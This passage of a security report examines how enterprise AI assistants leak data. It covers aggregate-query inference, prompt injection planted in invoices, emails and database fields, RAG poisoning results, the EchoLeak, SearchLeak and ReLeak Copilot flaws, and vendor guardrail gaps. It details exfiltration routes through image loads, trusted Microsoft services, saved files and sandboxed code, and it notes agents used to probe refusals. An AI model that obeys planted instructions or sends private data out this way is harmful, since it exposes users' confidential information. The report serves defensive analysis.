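A minimum group size therefore doesn't solve the problem. The subtraction works for groups of any size, provided that they differ by one person.

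Fixed reports make this harder. If the company publishes only one total per region, Ana can't request a total that leaves out Tom. But comparing monthly reports would still reveal Tom's pay if he was the only person to join that month and nobody else's pay changed. Catching such cases requires comparing each new answer with everything the person has already learned.

*SAFENLIDB* describes an attempt to train a model for this task. The researchers used a language model to find sensitive facts in invented databases and write sequences of queries that together exposed them. The sequences covered nine patterns of leakage, including pairs of complementary queries and inference from totals. For contrast, the researchers altered some sequences so they no longer leaked. The training examples also included written reasoning, first about whether an answer would break the rule and then about how to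 write the SQL.

After the first round of training, the model produced several answers to each question. Software checked each answer's safety judgement against the known label, then ran its SQL and compared the result with a reference. The second round trained the model to prefer answers whose safety judgement and SQL result were both correct. When a rejected answer had only one fault, the researchers replaced its correct half with the matching half of the preferred answer, so the two answers differed only in the faulty half.

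The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model correctly judged whether answering would leak protected data. SecureSQL is the older test by Song and colleagues, and ShieldSQL is the new one, with 540 conversations.

| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 64.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 52.2 | 69.1 |
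| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 63.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 60.2 | 79.1 |

The written reasoning mattered most. Without it, the trained Llama model scored 68.1% on ShieldSQL. GPT-4o caught 92% of the leaks in complementary queries but only half of those that relied on totals and similar summaries.

The ShieldSQL result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers made the test the same way they made the training data, then refined it by hand. On SecureSQL, which other people wrote, the better of the two trained models was still wrong in more than a third of cases. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better without special training.

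A model of this kind could flag a suspicious series of totals for someone to review, but it would have to compare different employees' conversations, because Ana could ask for one total and a colleague for the other.

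## How can a stored document give the model instructions?

A database only stores an invoice's text and returns it on request, but a language model has no fixed category for text that is only data. Before the model answers Ana, the assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, her question and the retrieved passages into one prompt. The model receives this prompt as a single sequence of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that it works with. The software can put a label before the invoice to mark it as content, but the label consists of tokens too. It makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the invoice, but the model still might.

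*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless example. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received a five-question algebra quiz and a request for worked answers. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

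The assistants were asked to solve the problems in the document, and the sixth problem was one of them, so it is hard to say exactly what they did wrong. An assistant that ignored every request it found in a file would have solved none of the problems. Ana has the same difficulty when she asks her assistant to fill in a form according to the notes at the bottom. She wants it to follow some of the text that other people wrote, but she can't list in advance which parts.

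### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Websites had a similar problem with SQL injection, and they largely solved it with the *parameterised query*. A developer writes the query with a gap in it:

```sql
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE login = ?
```

The database works out what this query does before it uses any value for the gap. The visitor's text arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the `login` column. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database searches for an employee with that text as their login and finds none. This protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text.

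According to David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, and websites went through a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made it rare. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to their applications without planning for prompt injection.

His main argument is that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so a prompt has no equivalent of the `?` placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a SQL query. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark the retrieved text as data, or search it for attacks. These measures lower the risk, but they rely on a learned distinction between instructions and data because the model has no built-in one.

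This argument is based on how current models work. It isn't a proof, and David C words it cautiously. A future design might separate the two kinds of text properly. For *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Boero (2026) interviewed five experts at a French security conference in October 2026 and reports that even the best models can't yet fend off these attacks.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring for stored text than for a single conversation, because the assistant may retrieve the same document many times. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction in only 2% of readings. If the assistant retrieves the document 100 times and the readings are independent, the chance that the instruction works at least once is

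1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

### How outside text gets into the index

An access control list doesn't record who wrote each sentence of a document, and much of the text in a company's systems comes from people outside the company:

- Anyone who knows Ana's email address can put text in her mailbox. Attackers already use this route. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the person reading them and that person's AI assistant.
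- Suppliers and job applicants send files, which employees then save in shared folders. A dishonest employee can add a file directly.
- Customers write support tickets. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, lists tickets among the carriers of planted instructions, along with documents, web pages and the results that tools return.
- Visitors to a website fill in forms with reviews, complaints and delivery notes. The website usually stores these in a database, where they become values in a column.

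The last route, a database, is easy to overlook because staff tend to think of its contents as the company's own information. The security company Trend Micro built a test agent called Pandora to study this route. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes a scenario in which a customer service employee asks the agent to summarise a customer's purchases. The customer's record contains an instruction planted in text that the customer supplied, such as feedback or delivery instructions. The model produces an email instead of a summary. The email looks like a notice from the company's own IT department but links to a malicious site, and the agent sends it to other employees.

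The database works correctly in this scenario. It stores and returns the customer's text as a value, and the employee is allowed to see the record. A parameterised query wouldn't help, because the text acts as an instruction only when the model reads the query's result. The attack depends on the agent's ability to send email. Without it, the employee would get a strange summary and nobody else would receive anything.

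Trend Micro also describes planted text that enters a store of embeddings. A search by meaning can then return the text to anyone who asks a similar enough question, so one entry can affect many users over a long period. Trend Micro demonstrated both cases on an agent it built itself. The demonstrations show that attacks can work this way, but they don't measure how often one would succeed against a commercial product.

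### Permissions limit the loss

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare a removal company's invoice with the relocation budget, and the invoice contains a planted instruction to collect salaries. The search filter correctly lets the invoice through, since Ana needs to read it. When the assistant follows the instruction, the database correctly returns the northern salaries, because the query carries Ana's identity. Every check passes because the checks cover only what Ana may see, not whether the request came from her.

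Permissions determine how much the removal company can get. When Ana asks about the invoice, the company can reach the three northern salaries and her 200 documents. If a director with access to every region asks about it, the company can reach all five salaries. The loss therefore depends on which employee asks, and an assistant with a powerful service account would expose everything that account can reach to the author of any document it reads. David C relays a proposal to address this by lowering the assistant's rights to those of the text's author while it handles that text.

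Sharing folders too widely adds to the risk, because a hostile file can reach the assistants of everyone with access to the folder. Tighter read permissions help, but they can't keep a hostile invoice from the employees who process invoices.

### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make it possible for a misled model to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison also coined the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

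Whether Ana's assistant meets all three depends on how the company has set it up:

| What the assistant does | Private data | Untrusted text | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the salary table and shows plain text | Yes | No | No |
| Also searches her documents, including invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also displays links and loads images from the web | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads suppliers' websites but no company data | No | Yes | Yes |

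Only the third version lets the removal company receive Ana's data. Changing the second version to the third may seem to affect only presentation, and a product team could easily do it without consulting security.

The outbound column is the easiest to get wrong. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen information, including a call to another service, a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks. If the assistant can search the web, its search terms also leave the company. An assistant that drafts replies to support tickets has an outbound channel because the reply goes to the person who wrote the ticket. So does an assistant that can write to a folder shared with a supplier.

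A single tool can also meet several conditions. A mailbox contains private messages and text from strangers, so an assistant that can read Ana's email meets the first two. If it can also send email, it meets the third. The danger comes from the combination, though companies may approve each connection separately and find each one reasonable.

The three conditions make theft possible but not certain, because the model still has to follow the planted instruction. Some other harms don't require all three. An assistant with permission to edit salaries could change one without sending anything outside, and Trend Micro's agent sent a fraudulent email without needing secret data.

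### Corrupted answers need no outbound channel

Planted text can also do damage by being false. Suppose someone adds a page to the index stating that the company pays 9,000 for relocation when the real figure is 4,000. The page contains no instruction, and nothing leaves the company. But when Ana asks about relocation, the assistant finds the page and she budgets for the wrong amount. Mu and colleagues call this *data poisoning* and treat it separately from retrieved text written to direct the model. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands won't catch a page of false figures.

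The best-known early test is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). To work, a planted text must rank among the passages that the search returns and then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. The test used three public collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, with 100 target questions for each collection and five planted texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, respectively.

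The size of the collection gave almost no protection against five planted texts among millions. The search passed only five passages to the model, and in the smallest collection an average of 4.8 of them were planted, so the model had hardly any correct text to compare them with. This is a fair test of whether planted texts can take over search results, but a weaker test of how a model handles a real disagreement between sources.

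Among the defences that the researchers tried, these did little:

- Rewording each question before the search reduced the success rates only to 87%, 93% and 79%.
- A filter for unusual wording couldn't catch most planted texts without also rejecting many genuine ones, because a language model had written them fluently.
- Removing duplicates changed nothing.

Instructions and false facts can both corrupt an answer, and it isn't clear that either is generally more effective. On the smallest collection, planted instructions succeeded 62% of the time with PaLM 2, compared with 97% for false facts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse with GPT-4o mini and questions from the same source, where instructions succeeded 94% of the time and false facts 62%. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but the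 model probably matters a good deal.

Planted text can also make an assistant refuse to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one such attack succeeded 85% of the time, but a method that made the model reason about its sources before answering cut this to 7%. An employee would notice a refusal but might not notice a wrong relocation figure until somebody claimed the money.

### One false text among correct ones

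Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, set up a more realistic conflict by planting one text per question in a collection of 2.68 million passages. The ordinary search found a correct source for each of the 921 questions. Every system used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, so the differences between them came from how they searched and handled the passages.

Korn tried two kinds of false text: a plainly written wrong statement, and an adversarial text designed to rank highly and undermine trust in the correct sources. The table shows how often each succeeded on questions the system had answered correctly before the attack.

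| System | Plain false text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then one answer | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Several models that debate the sources | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive system that compares many passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agent did much better than the simple system, perhaps because it could look for more sources when something seemed wrong. The recursive system resisted the adversarial text best. It wrote code to work through about 2,600 related passages, while the simple system read ten. Korn couldn't determine whether the recursive system reasoned better about the conflict or had far more correct text to outweigh the false text. The debating models are hard to recommend on this evidence because they failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

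The plain false text is probably the more important test for most companies because it also represents honest mistakes, such as an old policy that nobody deleted. The first three systems retrieved the false text only about 61.5% of the time. When the simple system retrieved it, nearly half of the previously correct answers became wrong. Users would also rarely have received a warning. Under the adversarial attack, the simple system gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in at most 7.5% of cases.

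### Do defences against poisoning work?

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences. The best, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then checks the rest against information from the model's training. It reduced the success rate of false facts from 62% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. Two filters based on the statistical properties of the text barely lowered the success rate of false facts, to 60% and 61%.

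TrustRAG may do worse on a company's internal documents than in these tests. Its second check relies on what the model learned in training, which includes a lot about the public facts in the tests but nothing about an unpublished relocation policy.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, retested several defences in October 2026, mostly with Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, and found that the results depended heavily on the set-up. Two detectors looked for suspicious patterns in the search scores. Each stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim when there was one planted passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five. A single planted passage presumably stands out from the other search results, whereas five can fill the results and leave no other passages to compare them with.

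With one planted passage, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. A newer model might respond better, but a company shouldn't assume that such a warning is harmless.

TrustRAG's measured effect also depends on how researchers count successful attacks. On the first of those sets, a simple text search found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 responses, with or without the defence. But many of the defended responses mentioned the claim in order to question it. When a second model judged whether each response endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. It remains unclear how much TrustRAG harms answers to ordinary questions, because the judging model couldn't decide whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers were correct, compared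 with 80 of 200 without a defence.

Adding more correct text to the index is a simpler protection. When Zhang and colleagues added extra passages with the right answers, the success rate of false facts fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added even more. The type of adversarial text that Korn later used was more persistent, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

Company search benefits less from this than searching an encyclopedia does. Many encyclopedia pages may state the capital of a country, but only one company policy may state the relocation allowance, so a false page would have just one true page to compete with. Copying the policy into more places would strengthen the correct answer for a while, but would leave several outdated copies when the allowance changed.

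Controlling what enters the index avoids that problem, but researchers have paid it little attention. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which described attacks that started with planted content. Of 56 papers on defences, only four focused mainly on the stored content, either checking where it came from or tracing bad answers back to it. Ana's company could start by letting only HR edit the folder that contains the relocation policy, and having the assistant answer questions about pay and benefits from that folder alone.

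## What have flaws found in real products shown?

Security researchers have extracted data from commercial products by giving an assistant hostile instructions. The best-documented cases are three disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails, chats and files. In all three, Copilot read only what its user had permission to read, so the access control lists worked. The controls that failed were meant to stop an attacker's instructions from reaching the model or company data from leaking out.

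Researchers normally report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish the details after the vendor fixes it. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much harm it could do. A high score doesn't mean anyone has used the flaw against a real company.

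### EchoLeak, June 2025

In January 2025 the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could take data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Aim told Microsoft at the time and published the details on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

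Zero-click means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they do have to use Copilot. If a stranger had sent Ana such an email, nothing would have happened until one of her questions led Copilot to retrieve it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot retrieved Aim's test email for questions on various topics, so the need for a matching question gave little protection.

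Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attacker could get any text in the model's prompt. This included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Four safeguards failed:

- A classifier that screens incoming content for planted instructions let the email through. Ravia considers such emails hard to detect, because instructions meant for a model can pass for instructions to the person who receives the email.
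- A filter that removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing a link.
- The web page's *content security policy*, a list of addresses from which the browser may load content, included a Microsoft service that would itself contact outside addresses.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, but the attacker could keep the hostile email out of the citations.

The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but a confused deputy flaw let the browser reach that server through Microsoft's service.

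Ravia sees the same problem in the model and uses the term *LLM scope violation* for cases where text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The problem is old, but Ravia argues that a narrow name helps people build a specific defence, as it did with one common kind of memory error. Aim's report also advertises such a defence.

EchoLeak casts doubt on the idea that several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one, because an attacker can work on one safeguard at a time and keep whatever succeeds. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 0.1⁴ of attacks, or one in 10,000, would get past them all. Against an attacker who works on them one at a time, extra safeguards make an attack slower to develop, but they don't make the finished attack 10,000 times less likely to work.

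The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3. According to the security company Field Effect, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Field Effect reported no evidence of real attacks, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. But Copilot remained vulnerable for about four months after Aim reported the flaw.

Ravia, whose team had a working attack on Copilot, knew of no setting that would have stopped it. The title of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* may give the impression that a careful administrator could have prevented the attack.

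Aim found EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) later published a case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, in November 2025. Their subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, meaning that researchers broke a product in actual use. The paper's abstract reports no criminal attack. Among other remedies, Reddy and Gujral propose *provenance-based access control*, which would base permissions partly on where a text came from.

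### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds company emails, meetings and files. In this case the victim had to click a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so software that blocks suspicious links was unlikely to stop it. The click started a search that the victim hadn't typed, and the search ran with the victim's permissions.

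The attacker's instructions arrived with the link and didn't need to be in any stored document, so a company could have checked every file in its index and still been vulnerable.

According to Varonis, the attacker could reach emails, calendar entries and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that Copilot had indexed, which might include salary information. The worked example took only the subject line of one email, but that can contain a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes and password-reset links often stay valid for several minutes. An attacker could use one to enter an account unrelated to Copilot.

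SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses. The search page treated text in the link as an instruction to the model. A safeguard made risky content in the answer harmless only after the model had finished writing, but the browser started displaying the content before then. The content security policy trusted Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which would contact outside addresses on request. EchoLeak had exploited the same kind of trust in a different Microsoft service a year earlier.

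Varonis notes that web developers have known about the last two types of weakness for years. It advises security teams to review which addresses their policies trust and to treat an unfinished answer as unsafe. This is good advice for anyone who builds an assistant, but Copilot's customers couldn't have changed its policy or display code, which belong to Microsoft. They could watch for unusual links or reduce the content that Copilot indexes.

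Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft's own catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-42824*, lists the flaw as not exploited.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on the scale it uses for its own products, but gave it a score of 6.5 on a separate scale, where that counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web disputed this, and found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US database.

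The difference of one point comes from whether the victim's click counts. For a flaw of this kind, version 3.1 of the scoring system adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack, then rounds up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u

The 0.56 represents a serious loss of secrecy with no change to the data. The next three decimals represent an attack that works over a network, is simple to carry out and needs no login. The last factor, u, is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. This gives

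with a click: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

without a click: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists SearchLeak as needing user interaction and gives it a severity score of 6.5, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists it as needing none and gives it 7.5. The attack did need a click, so 6.5 is the better score. But a customer comparing scores alone would have considered SearchLeak much less serious than EchoLeak, even though the two flaws exposed much the same data.

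### Other Copilot flaws in 2026

Varonis also found two flaws in consumer versions of Copilot, Reprompt and CoSnitch. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch in August 2026, after it had been fixed. CoSnitch has a score of 8.8, according to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026).

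Two other cases involved a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which an assistant can run code without reaching other systems. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reports that researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, found a way out of Copilot's sandbox in February 2026 and that Microsoft fixed the flaw by mid-March. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw in the sandbox's network block in Copilot Cowork, an agent that acts with its user's permissions. The flaw could expose emails, files and chats, and Microsoft mitigated it by 19 August, eight weeks after it was reported.

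Other flaws, without memorable names, have received almost no attention. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) list two from May 2026, with severity scores of 7.5 and 6.5. Each entry describes in one sentence how an unauthorised attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose information.

### ReLeak, December 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025, so ReLeak comes from the same research group as EchoLeak.

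All three attacks began with an outsider's email. The victim didn't have to open it, because Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary work question. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed in every case, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The attacks differed in how the data left:

- **Images.** The browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, and Bing passed confidential data to an outside server.
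- **Files.** Copilot saved a document in OneDrive or SharePoint, and Microsoft's servers sent data out while processing it in the background.
- **Code.** Copilot ran a program that sent data straight to an outside server, although it ran in a sandbox that should have had no network access.

The image flaw suggests that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak too narrowly, perhaps by blocking the particular request that Varonis used without stopping Bing from relaying data in other ways. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak used a similar outbound channel but needed a click. Cato had reported all the ReLeak flaws by 20 August, so the similar channel was available within about eleven weeks of the SearchLeak fix.

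The file flaw would have been especially hard for a user to notice. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even though nobody had opened the saved file. Ana could have read a harmless answer and closed Copilot before anything was sent. A filter that inspected only the text of answers might not have helped, because the data left through the file.

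Microsoft promised in its documentation that the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out. The code flaw showed that this was wrong, so a customer who read the documentation carefully would have misjudged the risk. Counting Rubrik's discovery and the Cowork flaw, Microsoft's assistants had three known sandbox failures in one year. Antipov adds that agents built with two other Microsoft tools can use the same code feature, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

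Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The exact report date for each flaw wasn't published, so the time each fix took can only be given as a range. The code flaw took 28 to 50 days to fix, the file flaw 83 to 105, and the image flaw 87 to 109.

The code flaw, which Microsoft rated critical, has a severity score of 8.6. Antipov reports that the score was originally 7.4. The scoring system has a second formula for flaws whose effects spread beyond the faulty component. For a serious loss of secrecy, that formula gives 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. The assessors may therefore have changed their minds about whether asking Copilot an ordinary question counts as interaction. Antipov couldn't confirm public scores for the other two flaws.

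News reports differ on two details that matter to customers:

- Pixel Magazine considers the problem solved for those who keep Microsoft 365 up to date, which suggests that customers had to install something. Faisal reports that the fixes were on Microsoft's servers and that its advisory asked customers to do nothing.
- The introduction to Faisal's article credits Microsoft with the statement that no customers were affected. The article itself attributes a weaker statement to Cato, which knew of no affected customers. Antipov and Pixel Magazine also attribute it to Cato.

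### Has too little changed since EchoLeak?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted by Faisal. Their strongest evidence is that an email from a stranger could still direct the model without Microsoft's defences catching it. Relaying data through a trusted Microsoft service also worked in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak image attack.

Copilot had gained more ways to act in the meantime, however, and Cato used its ability to write files and run code to get data out. Microsoft could have closed every channel that Aim found in 2025 and still had new ones to close in 2026. This partly excuses its engineers, but it doesn't help customers much, since Microsoft also decided when to release those features.

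Published attacks also can't show how much the defences improved. Researchers write about the attempts that succeed, so even if a classifier stopped far more attacks in 2026 than in 2025, the published reports would cover only its failures. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run the same large set of attacks against both versions of the classifier and publish every result.

AI agents may have made the flaws easier to find. Researchers at Cato directed agents that proposed tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can also use this method to work through safeguards quickly, one at a time.

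### How much weight the cases can bear

The table compares the main cases. In each one, the attacker could get data that Copilot could reach with the victim's permissions, and there is no known misuse.

| Flaw | What the victim did | How data left | Reported | Fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Image in the answer | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Image in the answer | Not published by Varonis | Early June 2026 | 6.5 |
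| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a question | Image in the answer | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| ReLeak, files | Asked Copilot a question | Background processing of a saved file | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| ReLeak, code | Asked Copilot a question | Program run by Copilot | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

Microsoft gave the flaws CVE numbers and fixed them, so there is little reason to doubt that they existed. It is harder to tell how dangerous they were, because Aim, Varonis and Cato all sell security products and benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. Ravia, for example, writes that EchoLeak completely compromised the "integrity" of Copilot's data. In security, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed the data, but EchoLeak copied it.

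More seriously, neither Ravia nor Varonis gives a success rate, which a company would need to estimate its risk. If Copilot retrieved a hostile email for one question in 500, most employees might never have triggered the attack, but at one question in five, nearly everyone who received the email would have.

The lack of known misuse is only partly reassuring. Microsoft runs the servers and has the best records of activity on them. Windows Central reported that Microsoft said bad actors hadn't accessed sensitive user data through EchoLeak. Cato had no sign of real attacks using ReLeak, but it doesn't have Microsoft's records. Customers would have had trouble checking, because some of the stolen data would have left through Microsoft's own services and might have looked like ordinary traffic.

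These cases also can't show whether Copilot is less safe than its competitors. According to Villamil, around 20 million people use it, which makes it an attractive target for criminals and for researchers who want attention. Microsoft also publishes entries for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers. A vendor that fixed similar flaws without announcing them would have a shorter public record, even if its product were no safer.

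## What do vendors' guardrails check, and how well do they work?

In all three ReLeak attacks, an email from a stranger got past Microsoft's protections against planted instructions. Those protections are *guardrails*, which check what enters or leaves a model, usually using rules or another model. Companies that build their own assistants can get similar checks from their cloud and database vendors. The products have similar names but inspect different texts, and some never inspect the documents an assistant retrieves.

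### Where a guardrail can look

Suppose again that Ana asks her assistant to compare the removal company's invoice with the relocation budget, and that the invoice contains a hidden instruction to collect salaries. A guardrail can inspect the text at three points:

- **Ana's question.** A check here can catch an employee who tries to talk the model out of its rules or pastes in a customer's card number. Ana's question is harmless, so the check finds nothing.
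- **The retrieved text or tool result.** The hidden instruction arrives here, with the invoice. This is the only point at which a check can stop it before the model reads it.
- **The answer.** The model has now read the instruction. A check can still look for confidential data or for a link to an unfamiliar website.

Agents also send requests to tools, which adds another point to check. If an agent puts northern salaries into a web search, a check on its answer comes too late to stop the leak. Microsoft therefore offers separate checks on the *tool call* (what the agent sends) and the *tool response* (what comes back), though both are still in preview.

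The checks also use different methods. Pattern matching finds data with a fixed form, such as card numbers. A classifier is a model trained to label text as harmless or hostile. A *model judge* is a general language model used to check whether text breaks a written policy. Some products have no separate check, only an instruction telling the main model to ignore commands in retrieved text.

*Spotlighting*, a Microsoft technique, is a more elaborate version of such an instruction. Microsoft (2025) describes three methods: putting random markers around the outside text, inserting a special character throughout it, or converting all of it to another encoding. The developer then instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft offers the encoding method as an option, off by default. According to its documentation, this method makes documents longer, and the model sometimes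 confuses users by mentioning the encoding.

### Many checks leave out the retrieved text

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one detector for attacks in the user's prompt and another for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft's list of default protections for text models on Azure, its cloud platform, includes the first detector but not the second. The defaults would therefore check Ana's prompt for attacks but would not check text from the removal company for hidden instructions.

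If a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail omits tool responses, they won't be scanned, however strict the model's settings are. Microsoft's guide wrongly calls the "High" threshold for violent or hateful content the most restrictive. That threshold flags only the most severe content, so it blocks the least.

Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, has a similar gap. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as *user* prompts. Developers tag the user's words so that the filter doesn't mistake the developers' own instructions for an attack. On two of Bedrock's interfaces, prompt attacks aren't filtered if the developer leaves out the tags.

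The tags can also exclude retrieved passages from the guardrail's checks. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of a RAG application whose search results come from trusted documentation, where the developer may need to check only the user's question. That makes sense for product manuals, but Ana's index holds both HR policies and suppliers' invoices, and a developer who followed the example there would leave the invoice unchecked.

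AWS acknowledges the gap in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which gives developers code for three extra checks that run before the model starts, before each tool call and after each tool result. The code needs testing before anyone relies on it. The article recommends running the first check on retrieved documents as well as user input, but the sample code checks only the latest user message. The third check applies the rules for model *output* to tool results, while the AWS guide to the prompt-attack filter shows that filter configured for *input*. If a developer copied the code, the filter might never run on the invoice.

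Since June 2026, AWS customers have also been able to apply the same guardrails at a gateway between an agent and its tools, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The gateway is outside the agent's code, so developers don't have to write the check for each new agent that uses the gateway. At launch, the feature was available in five regions.

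Databricks is moving in the same direction. Its older design, described in *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, sends a model judge only the last user message or the model's reply. It leaves out earlier messages and the data in tool calls, so the judge could see the invoice only if the application had pasted it into the user's message. If the judge fails or takes too long, the system blocks the request, which is safe but means that a fault in the judge stops the assistant.

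The newer design, still in beta, can check the output of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* explains that the settings form selects this check by default, but developers who create the policy in code have to request it. If the policy is set up in the form, the judge also receives the last ten turns of a conversation with a model, so it has a better chance of catching an employee who gradually works up to a forbidden request.

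By default, the new design also releases an answer in pieces. It checks recent text in overlapping windows, holds back a short section at the end and sends the rest to the user. If a later window fails the check, the user keeps what has already arrived. SearchLeak exploited a related weakness in Copilot, which displayed its answer before a safeguard had finished processing it. Databricks releases only text that has passed a check, which is considerably safer but doesn't guarantee that nothing sensitive will get out. Customers can have the system check the whole answer before releasing any of it, and for salary data the extra wait seems worth it.

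Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts, answers and common document formats, including PDFs and Word files. Each company decides how confident the service must be before it acts, and whether to block the text or only log it. Model Armor returns a verdict, and the application that called it has to do the blocking. The service also checks for malicious links, but this probably wouldn't have helped against the Copilot flaws that let data out through Microsoft's own trusted services.

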